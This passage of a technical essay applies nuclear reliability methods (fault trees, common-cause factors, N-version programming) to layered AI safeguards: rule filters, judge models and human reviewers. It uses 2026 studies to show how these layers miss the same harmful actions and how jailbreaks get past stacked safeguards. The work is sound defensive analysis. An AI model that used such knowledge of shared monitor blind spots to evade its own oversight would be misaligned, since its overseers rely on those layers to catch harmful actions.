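| R2, J2, H1 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1, J1, H2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| R1, J2, H1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| R2, J1, H1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

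The combination that came last in the original list is now twice as likely as any other. With 100 harmful proposals a year, the company would expect one to get through about every 22 years instead of every 74. The four cut sets that truncation had dropped, which seemed to contribute less than 0.2 percent of the risk, now make up 71 percent of it.

The new total is slightly too high because simple addition counts some proposals more than once. For example, a proposal falls under two cut sets if all three release failures occur and the reviewer would also have made a mistake. Counting each proposal once gives about 4.2 × 10⁻⁴.

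The result also changes the company's priorities. Halving the judge's rate of wrong decisions would lower the total by about 17 percent. Separating the three release processes, so that one mistake could affect only one layer, would lower it by about 71 percent.

A seed value of about 0.063 for each release failure, the cube root of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, is enough to keep all eight cut sets on the list. Without seeds, the software would drop the same four cut sets as before at a limit of 10⁻⁶. The analyst could then write a correct recovery rule for the release failures and still report a total of 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, because the cut sets the rule applies to would already be gone.

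The order of the failures also affects the result. Operators' errors usually follow one another in time, but one bad release can cause all three failures at once, so the analyst has to choose which to put first. Starting with H2 gives 0.002 × 0.5005 × 0.5005, or about 5 × 10⁻⁴, twice the earlier figure. Herberger and Boring's objection then also applies, because the joint probability of H2 and R2 would be 0.001001, slightly more than the 0.001 probability of R2 alone. Starting with the least likely failure avoids this problem. Herberger and Boring's formulas give any pair the same joint probability in either order.

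### How much depends on the chosen level

The engineer's choice of "high" affects the result far more than any of these details. Here is the same calculation at each level:

| Dependence between releases | All three release failures | Total | Years between successes at 100 harmful proposals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 74 |
| Low | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 69 |
| Moderate | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 56 |
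| High | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 22 |
| Complete | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 8 |

With low dependence, the release process adds only about 7 percent to the original total, and the company would have little reason to change it. With high dependence, the total more than triples. Two competent engineers could read the same interview notes, disagree about the level of dependence and recommend different budgets.

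If harmful proposals arrive evenly through the year, high dependence implies that all three layers are off together for about 2.2 hours a year, compared with about 83 seconds under low dependence. The company's release logs from a few years might show which figure is closer, and an estimate from those logs would be better than any of the formulas.

Two values in the example still need revising. One is the reviewer's error probability when the filter and judge are both off. Low dependence would raise it from 0.05 to about 0.098 and increase the total by about 5 percent. The other is the probability of three wrong decisions in a row, which remains at 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ because the calculation treats those mistakes as independent.

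## Estimating common-cause failure between automated layers

THERP's levels describe how one human error affects the chance of another. They don't fit a rule filter and a judge model, which check the same action within moments of each other and aren't affected by stress or shift changes. For machines, reliability engineers estimate common-cause failures using parameters drawn from records of past failures. For software, they also have a theory of why separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

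### The beta factor

The simplest parameter is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the rest of its group. If Q is the probability that one component fails, the model splits it in two:

Q = (1 − β) × Q + β × Q

The first part covers the component's own failures, which the model treats as independent. The second covers shared failures, and the model assumes that each one disables the whole group.

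Suppose the AI company replaces its judge with three similar judge models, any of which can block an action. Each misses 5 percent of harmful actions, and beta is 0.1. Each judge then misses 4.5 percent of harmful actions through independent failures and 0.5 percent through a failure shared by all three.

| How all three judges miss | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate misses coincide | 0.045³ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
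| The shared cause occurs | 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Total | | 0.0051 |

Multiplying the three judges' miss rates would give 0.000125, about a fortieth of this total. The shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each judge's misses but 98 percent of the cases all three miss. Adding a fourth similar judge would lower the total by less than 2 percent, while halving beta would nearly halve it.

Once one judge has missed an action, the probability that a particular second judge also misses it rises from 0.05 to about 0.14. When one of several redundant components fails at a plant, NRC staff similarly raise the failure probability of the others, even if tests show that those still work. The NRC's handbook for these assessments, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), explains that a joint failure remains unlikely even after the adjustment, so staff would normally expect the other components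 to work. Likewise, an AI team that investigates one judge's miss and finds that the second judge caught the action has learned little about how often both miss.

### What the alpha-factor model adds

The beta factor has no place for a shared cause that disables two components out of three. The alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses in its plant models, has a separate parameter for each number of failed components:

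αₖ = events in which exactly k components failed / all failure events in the group

Suppose, with invented counts, that the company has records of 100 failure events among its three judges. One judge failed in 90 of them, two failed together in 6, and all three failed in 4. The alpha factors are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. If any one judge can block an action, the probability that all three miss is:

(α₁Q)³ + 3 × (α₁Q) × (½α₂Q) + α₃Q

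The middle term covers two judges sharing a miss while the third misses separately, which can happen in three ways. It includes a factor of one half because each judge belongs to two possible pairs. With Q at 0.05, the terms are about 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.002, which add up to 0.0023. This is less than half of the 0.0051 from the beta factor, although both calculations assume that a tenth of each judge's misses have a shared cause. The total is lower here because some of the shared misses leave one judge working.

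These formulas assume staggered testing, in which staff test the components in turn. A company that ran every test case through all three judges would need different weights. It could also skip the formulas and count the cases that all three missed.

### The records behind the nuclear values

Nuclear values come from decades of failure reports that US plants submit to an industry database. Idaho National Laboratory reviews the reports for the NRC to decide which failures had a common cause. For failures to start in pairs of motor-driven pumps, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives α₂ as 0.0107, so about one failure event in 93 involves both pumps. The beta of 0.1 in the judge example was chosen only for convenience and is more than nine times as high.

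The value varies with the cause of failure. For the same pumps, it is 0.0152 for design, 0.0194 for human actions and 0.0347 for the environment. It also varies with the type of component. Because joint failures are rare, analysts start from an average over many kinds of equipment, then adjust it with the component's own record. When Ma and colleagues replaced the general average with one for each type, the starting values doubled or tripled for strainers and fell by 40 to 70 percent for pumps and generators.

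Even these records include few recent common-cause events, with only 13 for 2017 to 2020 compared with 164 for 1997 to 2001. Two of the 13 were complete failures of the whole group. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that analysts may soon need a new method to get meaningful estimates.

A further limitation, which matters more for AI, is that the NRC's models normally group only components that do the same job in the same system, and the formulas assume that all members of a group are equally reliable. The handbook advises against grouping ordinary emergency diesel generators with significantly different backup generators, although it accepts that separating them can understate the risk because the same maintenance practices may affect both. Different types of machine do sometimes fail together, as in 1998, when the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven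 pumps at the Sequoyah plant. The NRC recommends treating this kind of link as an uncertainty because there are too few such events to support a numerical estimate.

The AI company's original safeguards are a rule filter, a model and a person, which are too different to form one group under these rules. The alpha-factor model could cover three similar judges, but the company mainly wants to know how its different layers fail together.

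### Why AI safeguards have no such records

Nobody has compiled a comparable record for AI safeguards. Building one would require developers to report failures to a common database, in enough detail to determine which failures shared a cause. It would also require a count of the harmful actions the safeguards stopped, because a failure rate can't be calculated from a list of incidents alone.

The components would also have to stay the same long enough to collect useful failure records. The NRC can pool 15 years of pump failures because a pump in 2020 works much like one in 2006. An AI company changes its judge model far more often, and failures of the old model may be poor evidence about the new one. Even if the judge stayed the same, the records could go out of date when attackers changed their approach.

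Nuclear engineers have a similar gap for software. In July 2026, Ma and colleagues reported that Idaho National Laboratory was still studying whether operating records could support common-cause estimates for digital controls. Researchers at the laboratory have also tried to build estimates from features of the system. Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022) propose a modified beta factor for software in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*. They stress that their case studies use very limited design and test data to demonstrate the method and do not evaluate real systems.

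Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) extend this work to failures that cross between systems in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*. In their examples, they group components by shared input, functional requirements or design, so one component can belong to several groups. This approach would suit the AI company better than a single group of identical parts, because the company could form one group for each support that several layers use. It would still have to find a number for each group.

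### Why separately built software fails together

Separating the layers completely might reduce common-cause failures. Software engineers tested this idea with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without communicating. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped the teams would make different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even perfect separation would not normally make the failures independent. Their model gives each input a difficulty, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. On any one input, two separately written versions fail independently, so the probability that both fail is the difficulty squared. Averaging over all the inputs gives:

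P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the estimate from multiplying the layers' failure rates. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs and can't be negative, so on average multiplying underestimates joint failure unless every input is equally hard.

Applied to safeguards, suppose that two layers come from separate teams and that half of all harmful actions are harder to recognise than the rest:

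| Harmful actions | Each layer misses | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Hard half | 0.19 | 0.0361 |
| All, on average | 0.10 | 0.0181 |

If the layers failed independently, the probability that both miss an action would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The variance in miss rates adds 0.0081, because each half's rate is 0.09 from the mean, bringing the total to 0.0181. The hard half accounts for 95 percent of the first layer's misses. An action that the first layer misses is therefore probably a hard one, and the second layer's chance of missing it is 0.181 instead of 0.10.

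The gap grows with the number of layers. With ten such layers, the true probability that all of them miss is about 300 times the product of their individual miss probabilities.

The gap also grows when the difficult cases are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every version's failures fall within the same 1 percent of inputs. A single version fails with probability 0.0058. Multiplication gives a probability of 0.000034 that two versions both fail, but the correct figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher, so adding the second version removes only about a third of the failures.

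The engineer's questions about the release process would not reveal this kind of dependence. Two layers could have different base models, training data, owners and servers, so that every answer suggests independence, and still miss the same actions because those actions are hard to recognise. In the company's fault tree, this affects the cut set with three wrong decisions, R1, J1 and H1, whose probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ still assumes independence. If each of those layers missed 0.5 percent of the easy half of actions and 9.5 percent of the hard half, which keeps the average at 5 percent, the cut set's probability would rise to about 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, making it the largest in the tree again.

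The model explains dependence better than it predicts it. To estimate the difficulty of one input, an engineer would have to run many separately written versions on it, and few projects have more than two or three. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers can't multiply two failure rates of one in a thousand to claim one in a million, and have to measure the combined system. The formula also gives an average over the pairs of versions that teams might have produced, so a particular pair could do better or worse.

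### Using different methods on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that must work in different ways, for instance with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A × mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

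Covariance is positive if the two layers tend to be more likely to miss the same inputs. Unlike variance, it can be negative. Suppose layer A misses 1 percent of one half of the harmful actions and 19 percent of the other, while layer B has the opposite pattern. Each still misses 10 percent overall, but the probability that both miss an action is only 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0019 in either half. That is about a fifth of the 0.01 expected if the layers failed independently, and about a tenth of the 0.0181 expected if both had the same pattern.

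This gives the company a reason to combine a rule filter with a judge model instead of buying a second judge. A filter can catch an exact forbidden command in a text that misleads the judge, while a judge can detect a harmful purpose in wording that no rule covers. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured much weaker correlation between a filter and a judge than between two judges. But building the layers differently doesn't guarantee a negative covariance, since a harmful command that looks exactly like routine maintenance could get past both.

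Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Airbus deliberately used different software versions in the A320's flight controls. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps them catch such mistakes. Similarly, if an AI company forbade its filter and judge teams to talk, they might miss an error in the safety policy that both teams use.

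### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write the same program. It read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

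They then ran every program on a million further test cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst passed more than 99 percent of the tests.

At least two of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Irvine program failed only 97 times, and one Virginia program also failed on 94 of those cases. If the two programs had failed independently, they would have been expected to share about 0.2 failures.

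Some of the shared faults came from similar mistakes in reasoning. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. But identical mistakes did not always cause joint failures, and the cosine fault made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

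Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the experiment's students had followed a casual classroom process instead of proper N-version programming, testing had been inadequate, and the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also said that their own experiment, with six versions in six languages, had found very few identical faults.

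Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independent failures. They added that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement, since the students had already tested their own programs. Their strongest evidence was a later NASA experiment with 20 versions from four universities. One of their critics belonged to the team, and the development method was close to the one the critics favoured, but the failures were again not independent.

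The critics' point about scale has some merit. The programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one programming problem they studied. But the critics offered no experiment in which better methods produced independent failures.

Redundancy greatly reduced failures, although the result is often taken as proof that it doesn't work. A single version failed on average in about 700 cases per million, while groups of three that voted failed in about 40. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed in about one case per million. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular group.

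Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program, now that language models can write them at low cost. But if one model writes all the versions, they don't even meet Eckhardt and Lee's assumption of separate development.

### Assuming that the shared failure happens

Nuclear regulators had to approve digital controls without a reliable way to estimate shared software failures. Under a policy the NRC adopted in 1993, an applicant must assume that a software fault disables the redundant digital channels during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and must show with realistic calculations that the plant can cope. If the fault would remove a necessary safety function, the plant needs a backup that can perform that function or a suitable substitute and is unlikely to fail from the same cause.

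This avoids arguing over whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a million, but it can be expensive, and the extra equipment adds risks. Bao and colleagues call diversity the main defence against common-cause failure but note that it makes systems more complex, can introduce errors and may not cover every source of failure.

In 2022, NRC staff proposed allowing risk-informed alternatives, and the Commission approved an expanded policy in 2023. Applicants can still take the older route, but they may now instead use a risk assessment to argue that a particular shared failure matters too little to need a diverse backup, or that other measures deal with it adequately.

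Both assuming a shared failure and setting error probabilities to 1.0 show how much protection would be left. In the search for combinations, realistic probabilities later replace the 1.0 values, but under the 1993 policy the assumption stays and the design has to pass with the failure in place.

The AI company could apply both kinds of reasoning to its shared base model. Suppose the model misreads a harmful action, so the judge approves it. The reviewer then reads the model's misleading summary and approves the action too. With J1 and H1 at 1.0, only the rule filter remains, and it fails with probability 0.051. An analyst using the search would record that figure and estimate how often the model misreads actions this way. Under the regulators' approach, the company would have to decide whether stopping 95 percent of such actions is good enough, and add another protection if it isn't.

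If the three release failures occur together, no layer remains, so the design fails the test whether that happens once in 4,000 harmful proposals or once in 500 million. The company might pass if it made the customer database itself refuse large deletions and found a similar protection for commands on its servers. The same release process must not be able to change the database's limit. If the company preferred a risk-informed argument, it would have to defend the figure of one in 4,000, which rests on one engineer's choice of "high" dependence.

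## Measuring whether AI safeguards miss the same cases

The AI company's engineer still has no reliable figure for how often the filter, the judge and the reviewer all get the same action wrong, because the difficulty model's estimate rested on invented miss rates. The company can replace that estimate by measuring the overlap directly. Researchers published two such measurements of AI safeguards in 2026, and several other studies have counted the errors that different language models share.

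### The formula for two layers

Suppose one layer misses a share p₁ of harmful actions and another misses a share p₂. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, start from an exact formula for the share that both miss:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product of the two miss rates, and the second corrects for dependence. The correlation between the two layers' misses, φ (phi), is positive when the layers tend to miss the same actions, negative when they tend to miss different ones, and 0 when their misses are independent. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds whatever causes the overlap.

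A given correlation does more damage to good layers than to bad ones. With φ at 0.4:

| Each layer misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss if φ is 0.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4.6% | 4.6 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.41% | 41 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.04% | 401 |

Phi can reach 1 only if the two layers have the same miss rate. If one layer misses 5 percent of actions and the other misses 20 percent, the most they can both miss is 5 percent. Even then, the second layer misses many actions that the first one catches, so the correlation is not perfect. The highest possible value, with p₁ as the smaller miss rate, is:

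φ max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

For miss rates of 5 and 20 percent, the maximum φ is about 0.46. A measured φ of 0.4 would therefore mean that the second layer catches very little of what the first one misses, even though 0.4 looks moderate. Analysts should compare each φ with its maximum before comparing pairs of layers.

The formula covers only two layers, and correlations between pairs do not determine how often three layers all miss the same action. Suppose three layers each miss 5 percent of actions and φ is 0 for every pair, so any two layers both miss 0.25 percent. If all three fail independently, they all miss 0.0125 percent. But if the third layer also misses every action that the other two both miss, all three miss 0.25 percent, 20 times as many. Only a count of the actions that get past all three layers can distinguish these cases.

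### A rule layer and four judges

Yang tested layers much like the company's on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which were harmful enough that a safeguard should block them. One layer was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for forbidden patterns. The other four were judge models: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). The judges read each action without its human-written description, because the descriptions of harmful actions often named the threat.

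| Pair | Both miss if independent | Both actually missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges, each missing 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 3.5% to 7.3% |
| Rule layer missing 13.4%, judge missing 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 0.5% to 2.6% |

From these counts, φ is about 0.43 for the two judges and slightly below 0 for the rule layer and the first judge. The rule layer was less accurate than the second judge, but pairing it with the first judge let through about a quarter as many harmful actions as pairing the two judges did.

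To make such results easier to compare, Yang converts them into "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would produce the joint miss rate actually observed:

Equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the layers' own rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. Both judges miss 10.5 percent, so that is also their typical rate:

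ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = (−2.961) / (−2.250) ≈ 1.32

Two judges therefore give about as much protection as one and a third independent judges. The rule layer and the judge together give as much as 2.06 independent layers, which is more than two because they shared slightly fewer misses than independent layers would.

The other pairs followed the same pattern. When Yang counted an action as caught only if a layer blocked it outright, pairs of judges were worth between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, and the rule layer with any one judge was worth between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges together were worth only 1.65. All four missed the same 19 of the 560 actions, and the rule layer caught 17 of those.

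This measure can mislead when one layer is very weak. Yang also tried a simple list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 85.7 percent of harmful actions. Pairing that list with a judge that misses 10.5 percent gives about 1.87 equivalent layers even if the list catches nothing that the judge misses, because the list's high miss rate raises the typical rate. Anyone reporting equivalent layers should therefore include the value that complete overlap would give, which is 1.00 for the two judges above.

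### What one more layer adds

A company with three judges might want to know whether to add another judge or a rule layer. Of the harmful actions that the three Claude judges all missed, the GPT-5.5 judge and the rule layer caught these numbers:

| If a layer sends the action to a human, that counts as | All three Claude judges missed | GPT-5.5 caught | Rule layer caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss | 32 | 13 | 28 |
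| A catch | 26 | 21 | 22 |

Yang repeated the comparison for every set of three judges and added up the results, so one action can count up to four times. When escalation counted as a miss, the rule layer added 86 catches and a fourth judge added 22. When escalation counted as a catch, the totals were 31 and 21.

The totals change so much because the GPT-5.5 judge escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human, far more than any other layer did. Its miss rate is 1.4 percent if those count as catches and 9.8 percent if they don't. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on this choice, and each time, counting escalations as catches favored the judge that escalated most.

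Neither way of counting is right for every company, because an escalation only protects people if someone then stops the action. At the example company, every escalation is a miss whenever a release has switched off the routing to reviewers (H2). An analyst who counts escalations as catches in J1 should therefore include the reviewer's step separately in the tree. Otherwise the tree will overstate the company's protection, since the review may not happen.

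A layer's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it would add. Yang extended the rule layer with rules for cloud systems, which cut its miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. But the extended layer caught no additional actions that any set of three judges had let through. Almost all its new catches were actions that all four judges had also blocked. The list of 50 patterns, by far the least accurate layer, caught a few actions that the judges had missed.

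### Unfamiliar cases

The rule layer's low miss rate depended heavily on the test cases. Yang's actions came from three collections. Developers had tuned the rules on one and added missing rules after testing on another, and the rule layer missed about 6 percent of the harmful actions in each. The third collection covered cloud systems and other areas that the rules were not written for, and the rule layer missed 46 of its 87 harmful actions, or 52.9 percent.

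A layer like that can be of little use even if its misses are unrelated to the judge's. If it independently misses half of all harmful actions, about half of what the judge misses will still get through. A company should therefore measure both the overlap and the miss rate, using the kinds of actions it expects to face.

The layers' misses were also less independent on harder cases. Yang ran the rule layer and three judges on 558 risky code snippets from another team, and every layer missed most of them. The misses of the rule layer and each judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Misses for pairs of judges were still much closer to complete overlap.

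### Why independence was not established

A correlation near zero is weak evidence of independence when it is based on seven joint misses. The table's interval for the joint miss rate runs from 0.5 to 2.6 percent, so the true rate could be almost double the 1.4 percent that independence predicts.

Yang set a stricter test before collecting the final judge results, but after seeing results from an earlier set of judges. A pair passed only if the data showed that a miss by the rule layer changed the odds of a miss by the judge by less than a factor of two in either direction. No pair passed. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the data were consistent with the odds of a judge miss being anywhere from about a third to ten times as high when the rule layer missed as when it didn't.

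A looser test required φ to be below 0.30. Every pairing of the rule layer with a judge passed, but so did a pair of judges whose misses were clearly related. Yang had decided beforehand that the test would prove nothing if such a pair could pass it, and so discarded the test. The study detected no connection between the rule layer's misses and the judges' misses, which is encouraging but does not justify multiplying their miss rates in a safety calculation.

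When Yang repeated the test with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and the same version of Haiku as before, the judges still shared many misses with one another and few with the rule layer. But Sonnet 4.6 let only 21 of the 560 harmful actions through without blocking or escalating them, while the newer Sonnet 5 let through 95. After a model update, a company might therefore be able to rely on an old measurement for the general pattern, but it would need new miss rates.

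### Three ways to measure overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer a harmful request. They point out that "these safeguards fail together" can mean three different things:

| What stays the same | What the researcher counts |
|---|---|
| The harmful request | Requests that an attacker can get past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each |
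| The exact prompt | Prompts that get past both safeguards |
| The whole system | Successful attacks on all the safeguards working together |

The formula for two layers applies to the second row, where both safeguards receive the same prompt. Many experiments attack each safeguard separately, so they measure the first row instead. The two results can differ widely. For example, an attacker might get the same request past each safeguard, but only with different prompts, each of which the other safeguard would have stopped.

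The researchers put seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023, Vicuna and Llama-2. They were:

- a filter for improbable text
- a check for unusual strings of characters
- a separate guard model that classifies prompts and answers
- two probes, simple classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity
- an added instruction that encourages refusal
- a method that answers several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority

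They used 100 harmful requests and repeated the attacks three times.

### Repeating the attack as a control

When the researchers attacked each safeguard on Vicuna separately, the results looked like strong evidence of shared weaknesses. Across the 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the same attack several times against Vicuna with no safeguards. Requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the next, and the average correlation between runs was 0.620. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026. The three estimates behind the control average differed by as much as 0.094, so none of the five pairs clearly exceeded it.

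Some requests were easier to get Vicuna to answer than others, whichever safeguard was in place. When the researchers adjusted for this difference in difficulty, the average correlation among the 15 pairs of safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71 percent of it. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, difficulty accounted for 34 percent. The safeguards were not independent on either model, but the experiment could not show that any two of them shared a weakness specific to that pair.

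The control needs several repetitions. After two runs on Llama-2, the correlation between runs was 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. After a third run, the average fell to 0.304, and eight pairs exceeded it. The attack succeeded on so few requests that a few changes could alter the result.

### Safeguards that do nothing

Giving every safeguard the same prompts exposed a different problem. On 800 prompts from the attacks on Vicuna, neither the filter for improbable text nor one of the probes blocked any, so both passed on whatever Vicuna answered. Their φ was therefore exactly 1, which could be mistaken for complete dependence.

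Alotaibi and Ahmed could see this because they had also given the 800 prompts to Vicuna without safeguards. They recommend that anyone measuring overlap do the same. A safeguard whose results match those of the unprotected model adds no protection, however different its mechanism is.

The number of prompts a safeguard blocks can also be misleading. On Llama-2, the other probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its results had a correlation of 0.965 with the unprotected model's because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

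This also explains why the results differ from Yang's. The low correlation between rules and judges came from layers that each caught most harmful actions in the main test. Against the prompts used on Vicuna, several very different mechanisms caught almost nothing, so one could rarely catch what another missed.

### Testing the assembled stack

The guard model stopped almost every attack in the main experiment, so the researchers also tested the other six safeguards without it. They predicted that a request would get past all six together if it had got past each one separately. This prediction doesn't assume independence, because it uses the actual overlap between the separate results. It was still too low:

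| Model | Predicted from separate tests | Six safeguards together | Best of the six alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Vicuna | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |

On Llama-2, the six safeguards together did no better than the best one alone. On Vicuna they did somewhat better, but the improvement was less than half of what was predicted.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, since some change the prompt or answer that others examine. Chance in the attacks could also explain much of the gap. The attack succeeded on 14.7 percent of requests against unprotected Llama-2, and the correlation between runs was 0.304. By the formula for two layers, two runs would both succeed on only about 6 percent of requests, even though they had the same target. A prediction that requires success in six separate runs will therefore be too low even if the safeguards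 never affect one another.

The practical lesson is the same under either explanation. A company can't calculate the strength of its safeguards from separate attacks on each one.

The system's refusals of harmless requests are clearer evidence of interaction. Vicuna refused 8 of 100 such requests without any safeguards. When the researchers tested all seven safeguards separately, at least one refused 60 of the 100, but the complete system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. A stack can therefore refuse more harmless requests than separate tests of its safeguards suggest, while also giving users less protection than those tests suggest.

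The safeguards' measured strength also depends on the attack. The guard model let through 3 percent of attempts in the main experiment but 19 percent against a different kind of attack with a much smaller search budget. The overlap between safeguards could similarly change when an attacker adapts.

### Errors that language models share

Models from different developers can make the same mistakes, though companies often hope they won't. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those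 from different companies with different designs.

More recent studies have found the same with judge models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine judges from seven model families and asked how the sentences were logically related. The correct answer was the one most people had chosen out of 100. The average φ between judges was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

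Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time.

Effective votes measure how much information a panel gives when its members vote. Yang's equivalent layers apply when any one layer can block, so the two measures are not interchangeable. If a company gives each of its judges a veto, the more relevant result is the 51 items that all nine judges on the panel got wrong.

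Leading models may share even more errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across all the leading judges in the study, errors were about as strongly correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

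Some evidence on mixing developers is more encouraging. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops, and measured an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The whole panel was still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Choosing a judge from another developer may help somewhat, but a company should measure the benefit before relying on it.

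Another possibility is to compare how models write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file-compression method to estimate how much structure the outputs of 38 models shared. Pairs with the most different outputs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs with the most similar outputs. The relationship was fairly weak, so comparing outputs could help a company choose which judges to test together but could not replace testing them.

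Most of these studies measured general judgement and included no harmful actions to block. They support the pattern that Yang found among judges, but their correlations should not be used directly in a fault tree for safeguards.

### Mixing different mechanisms

Adding layers that work differently looks more promising than adding more judges of the same kind. Besides Yang's rule layer, the clearest example is in Anthropic's paper. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared a probe that reads Claude's internal activity with two separate classifier models that read the conversation. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain dangerous information, the probe's scores were less correlated with the smaller classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the smaller classifier stopped more attacks than averaging those of the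 two classifiers, although the probe takes almost no compute to run.

The probe and the classifiers learned from the same kind of data, so a different mechanism can help even without different training data. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes only about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier. If the probe gives a harmful exchange a low enough score, the classifier never examines it. A fault tree should therefore not count the classifier as a second layer that could stop the exchange by itself.

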